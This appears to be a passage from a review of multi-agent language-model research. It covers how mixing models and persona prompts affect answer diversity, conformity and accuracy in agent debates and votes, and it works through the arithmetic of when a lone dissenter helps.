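| Qwen and Llama, multiple choice | 48.3 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama and Ministral, mathematics | 62.0 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama and Ministral, multiple choice | 48.0 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 65.3 |

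The mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of the eight comparisons. The largest loss, by the team of Qwen and Llama agents on mathematics, is hard to trust. In the first round, before the agents had read each other's answers, at least one of the ten was right on only 19.3% of the problems. A single Qwen agent was right on 25.6% in the main experiment, so a team with five Qwen agents should have scored above 19.3% on this measure. The mixed team probably faced harder problems or ran with different settings.

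The multiple-choice results are more believable. All four mixed scores fall between those of the two models' own teams, as they would if the weaker model's votes lowered the team's score. Llama and Ministral's 62.0% on mathematics is an exception, if it holds up. Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers when it debated copies of itself, and perhaps Llama's answers helped it keep more of them. The mixed experiments used only 100 questions per task and two pairs of models.

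Mixing models didn't clearly make the agents more independent either. After the debates, 65% to 85% of agents in mixed teams gave the answer most common among their peers, about the same range as in most single-model teams. But the figure for mixed teams includes agents that had chosen that answer from the start, so it doesn't measure conformity alone.

Sela proposes a way to reconcile these results with the greater disagreement in the policy panels. When a question has a right answer, mixing models changes little because the evidence leads different models to the same conclusion. Copies of one model agree on questions of value because training gave them the same leanings, so mixing models reduces that agreement. Sela cites a debate study by Fang and colleagues in which mixed models converged as much as identical ones on questions with right answers.

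The explanation is plausible, but the results may not conflict. Sela measured how widely the votes were spread, while *M3MAD-Bench* and Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measured accuracy. A mixed team could spread its votes more on both kinds of question, but on mathematics most of the additional answers would be wrong. The debaters also read each other's answers, whereas Sela's evaluators did not. A fairer test would give the same panels both kinds of question, such as whether a city should cap rents and how many flats a given budget would pay for. It would measure the spread of votes before and after the agents talk.

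## Persona prompts for diversity, and their cost to correct agreement

A developer with access to only one model can't mix models, but can give each copy a different persona. The persona may be a profession (economist, doctor), an outlook (sceptic, citizen of a certain country) or a way of reasoning. This is meant to make the copies give different answers, or at least make different mistakes.

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared profession-based personas with reasoning-based ones, which they call cognitive lenses. One question was how to hide valuables from a toddler using a shoebox, an empty DVD case, duct tape, a tall bookshelf and a decorative pillow. Two of the agents' prompts contrast as follows:

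| Type of persona | Prompt | Likely effect on the toddler question |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | "You are a lawyer. You are good at law, politics, and history." | Little, since none of this knowledge applies |
| Way of reasoning | "You process all information through a critical and adversarial lens", followed by orders to question assumptions and look for what others overlook | The agent may ask whether the child can climb the bookshelf |

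A lens gives the agent a way to approach any question, whereas a profession specifies knowledge that matters only if the question calls for it.

### Older evidence on whether personas survive contact

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave groups of five GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss international survey questions, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent first answered alone, and the researchers excluded agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. After the discussion, each agent answered again in private.

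An agent that had disagreed with the other four changed its answer 46% of the time after a debate and 51% after a collaborative discussion. Nearly nine in ten of the dissenters that changed adopted the group's answer. But not every change was conformity, since members of the four-agent majority also changed their answers about 30% of the time, and 13–15% of agents changed even in groups that had agreed from the start.

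The agent that spoke first often changed its answer before anyone else had said anything, especially in divided groups. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to perceived peer pressure, because the agent knew who else was taking part. Alternatively, each agent's answers may be less stable on the questions that divide a group. Asking the agents twice with no discussion in between would help to separate these explanations.

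Some agents spoke as if they had another agent's nationality. In the debate on Ukraine, a Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". A search for such phrases found about one case per 200 messages in collaborative discussions. Cases were much rarer in debates, where the prompt told agents to defend their views, although the paper gives two different rates for debates (0.018% and one in 2,000).

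*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a persona makes an agent more consistent. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and filled in psychological questionnaires after every 12 themes. The table shows how many of the 40 questionnaire factors had no statistically significant change. "Low-influence" personas were outgoing and goal-oriented, and "high-influence" ones were sensitive and empathetic.

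| Model | No persona | Low-influence persona | High-influence persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 16 | 10 |

Personas seem to have helped Llama but not GPT-4o. Part of Llama's gain may be an artefact of sample size, because Choi and colleagues ran 20 conversations without personas but only 10 for each type of persona, and real changes are easier to miss in a smaller sample. They also paired similar personas, so the experiment couldn't show whether a very different partner would pull an agent away from its own persona.

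These models are several generations old, and the rates may not apply to current ones, but a developer still has to check whether agents remain different after they have talked.

### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much personas and mixed models each contribute to correct answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of questions on mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The table shows the voting results.

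| Agents differ in | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that number | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Persona and model | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Personas alone raised the best accuracy by half a point, mixed models alone by six points, and the two together by eleven. The debates produced nearly the same pattern. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports a similarly small benefit from personas when agents sort text into set categories.

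The most striking result, that two fully diverse agents beat sixteen identical ones, is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. Two votes form a majority only if they agree. If the agents are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ties are broken at random, the team's accuracy is

P(both right) + ½ P(exactly one right) = (p₁ + p₂) / 2.

This is the average of the two agents' accuracies, however different their mistakes are. Under that rule, the pair could have reached 67.7% only because its members were more accurate on average, perhaps because of their prompts or because the pair left out the weakest model. The argument doesn't apply to debates, where agents can change their answers, or to larger teams, where a vote can correct individual errors.

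The baseline is also an average over three single-model teams, so it includes the weakest model. In *M3MAD-Bench*, mixed teams easily beat the worst single-model team but rarely beat the best. A developer would need to see the mixed team compared with the best single-model team here too.

Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of "effective channels", or independent sources of evidence, in a team's answers. In their model, if each channel reveals any missing piece of evidence with probability α, the share of uncertainty left after K channels is at most (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.3, one channel leaves up to 70% and four leave up to 24%, so each added channel helps less than the one before. But channels in this model never mislead, so the model leaves out the main danger of diversity, which is that an agent can differ from the others and be wrong.

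The estimate of K uses a formula equivalent to the Vendi Score. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35, but voting accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Mixing models raised the estimate less, to about 1.25, yet accuracy reached 83.8%. Personas seem to have changed how the agents explained their answers more than which answers they got right.

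A test with GPT-5-mini shows how easily a prompt can produce a misleading gain. On formal logic, identical agents scored 0–6% and agents with different prompts scored 35–55%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option multiple-choice questions. A score near zero suggests that the default prompt led to unreadable answers rather than bad reasoning, and that any prompt that fixed the format would have helped.

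### How leaders narrow the range of ideas

Variety is valuable in itself for the many tasks that have no single right answer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 machine learning topics, with 50 proposals per topic. Most of the groups ran on DeepSeek-V3 and differed in their personas and in who led the discussion.

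The first score column below shows the Vendi Score of all the proposals together, and the second shows the average within a topic. A model judge rated quality out of 10.

| Group | All topics together | Within a topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students, no leader | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
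| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

The experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, although a developer might well choose them for variety. The proposals' titles kept combining the same few themes, such as multi-scale modelling and clinical use. The experts' proposals scored highest for quality, while the students' were the most varied and the most workable.

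It is less clear whether a leader narrows ideas compared with a group without roles. With all topics taken together, groups with a leader produced more varied ideas. Within topics, the paper reports a score of 3.09 for groups without roles, which would make the ideas from groups with a leader less varied, but a comparison elsewhere in the paper implies 1.66. Runs at two other sampling temperatures support the higher figure. In those runs, groups without roles scored 3.39 and 3.45, and groups with a leader scored 2.79 both times.

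The transcripts suggest how a leader could have this effect. In one, the leader assigned neuroimaging to one collaborator and its limitations to another. Both kept to these topics, and the final title recombined the leader's themes. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%. In a group without a leader, by contrast, a student raised the new problem of how to check causal assumptions when nobody knows the true causes.

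Calling the agents senior did not have this effect by itself. In Chen and colleagues' study, senior researchers in a group of equals produced slightly more varied proposals than junior researchers did (3.02 against 2.89). A developer who wants variety should therefore worry less about the agents' titles than about one agent setting the direction for the rest.

### Debate raises quality and costs some variety

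Nguyen and colleagues tested agents on four tasks: scientific ideas, persuasive essays, improvised solutions to practical problems, and creative writing. In each run, five agents each wrote an answer alone and revised it twice after reading the others' answers, and then a model judge picked one. Variety is the Vendi Score of the final answers from five separate runs. The table shows the published results averaged over the four tasks.

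| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma 3 12B | Variety, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 69.8 | 1.96 | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| Five separate answers, judge picks | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Debate, identical agents | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Debate, professions | 78.1 | 2.01 | 83.0 | 2.20 |
| Modified debate | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Debate improved quality by five to eight points on a 100-point scale and reduced variety by only 2–5%. Variety falls further with more rounds. When identical Qwen agents working on scientific ideas debated for five rounds instead of one, quality rose from 69.9 to 78.0 and variety fell from 2.54 to 2.38.

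The modified method, Creative-MAD, gives each agent a different perspective and shows it only the two answers least like its own. Its answers were 26% more varied than ordinary debate's with Qwen and 23% more varied with Gemma, at nearly the same quality. They were also much more varied than a single agent's, so the method more than reversed the loss of variety caused by debate. In a small test, human readers found its set of answers more varied on 35 of 40 questions. They preferred its answers on 9 questions and ordinary debate's on 10, with 21 ties.

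Agents assigned professions began their debates about as varied as agents assigned lenses but converged almost as fast as identical agents. Lenses slowed the convergence, and limiting what agents read slowed it more. Part of the lenses' advantage may come from repetition, because the software restated each agent's lens in every round, much as the simulated students were repeatedly given their personas.

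Nguyen and colleagues also claim to prove that answers can vary between runs only if agents stay varied within each run, but this doesn't follow. Five debates over what short story to write could each end in complete agreement and still produce five stories with nothing in common, such as one about a shipwreck and another about a lost letter. The proof assumes that when debates end in agreement, they end in similar answers. That may be common with copies of one model, but it needs to be measured.

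### When a dissenter helps

On questions with a right answer, variety matters only if it reduces mistakes. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Agents that are right | Share of questions | Majority | Lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | Right | None |
| 2 | 38.4% | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 9.6% | Wrong | Right |
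| 0 | 0.8% | Wrong | None |

A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent.

Now let the agents talk before they vote. If a right dissenter wins over the other two with probability r, and a wrong dissenter does so with probability w, the accuracy in per cent becomes

89.6 + 9.6r − 38.4w.

Suppose three agents independently answer a yes/no question, each with an 80% chance of being right, and decide by majority vote. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. Let r be the chance that a lone dissenter who is right persuades the others, and w the chance that one who is wrong does. Discussion helps only if r is more than four times w, because wrong dissenters are four times as common. With r at 50%, accuracy rises to 90.6% if w is 10% but falls to 86.7% if w is 20%. On harder questions, where each agent is right only 40% of the time, a lone dissenter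 is right more often than the majority, so protecting dissent makes more sense.

In a simple vote, one wrong dissenter does no harm because the other two agents outvote it. If the team has to agree, however, the dissenter can block the right answer on 38.4% of questions. A persona can also make an agent dissent regardless of the evidence. If one of the three always says "no", and "no" is correct half the time, the vote is right 80% of the time, which is no better than one ordinary agent.

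Silencing a correct dissenter does harm in another way. If two agents copy whichever speaks first, the team is unanimous but only 80% accurate. This is a realistic worry, since Baltaji and colleagues found that the first speaker had an outsized influence on the group's answer. Even if dissenters always give way to the majority, so that the vote stays 89.6% accurate, the developer loses a useful warning. When independent agents all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. After forced agreement, the developer can't tell which of these cases a unanimous answer came from.

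The values of r and w depend on the models. Some models, such as Ministral in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, readily give up correct answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that conformity on reasoning tasks also varies with how long agents interact and how large the majority is. Giving agents more detailed personas and having them reflect on their answers showed promise in reducing conformity.

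### Three ways to keep answers independent

Answering alone first gives every agent a view of its own, but the agents may not keep it. In both Baltaji's and Nguyen's studies, agents began this way and still moved towards each other. Chen and colleagues found mixed results. With GPT-5.1, writing alone first raised variety within topics from 1.66 in the standard discussion to 2.53, but having agents take turns and read the whole history raised it to 2.82. With DeepSeek agents without distinct roles, the turn-taking format also did better, at 3.13 against 2.67. Writing alone is most useful if the software saves the first answers, so that a developer can count them or compare them with the final ones.

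Limiting what agents read worked well for creative tasks, where it kept most of the quality that debate adds. With lenses in place, variety on scientific ideas rose from 2.75 when agents read the two most similar answers to 2.88 when they read two random answers and 3.04 when they read the two most different ones.

The same rule could backfire on questions with a right answer. Suppose four of five agents are right, and the wrong answer is the most unusual. Each correct agent would read the wrong answer alongside three others in an ordinary debate, but alongside only one other under Creative-MAD's rule, so the wrong answer would get twice the weight. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such questions, and showing agents a random selection of answers would be safer for them.

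Combining agents' answers without requiring agreement protects their independence best, because they never have to read each other's answers. It also takes less computation than a debate. On Yang and colleagues' questions, the best fully diverse team scored 76.9% by voting and 77.4% by debating, so debate added almost nothing. The forecasting experiment gave similar but inconclusive evidence.

In creative work, having a judge choose among five separate answers kept their variety but lost most of the quality gain from debate. Debate therefore suits a team that needs one good essay, while a team looking for many ideas could keep several answers from each run instead of having a judge pick one.

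### Different answers in the same voice

None of this shows that the agents sound different. Agents playing a lawyer and a doctor can recommend opposite policies in the same polished style, and two agents with very different voices can agree completely. Nguyen et al. and Chen et al. score finished texts that a judge selected or an agent compiled from the discussion, so their measures can't show which agents sounded alike.

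The effective number of answers in the study by Yang and colleagues comes closer, because it compares the agents within a team. But, like any Vendi Score, it doesn't take into account who wrote each message, and it can rise when only the content differs. Baltaji and colleagues do consider the speaker when they search for agents that claim another nationality, but their search finds only agents that explicitly state the wrong one.

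A developer could test whether agents have distinct voices by showing readers each agent's earlier messages on other subjects, then asking them to identify who wrote each message in a discussion with the names removed. If the readers do no better than chance, the personas have not produced distinct voices, however varied the answers are.
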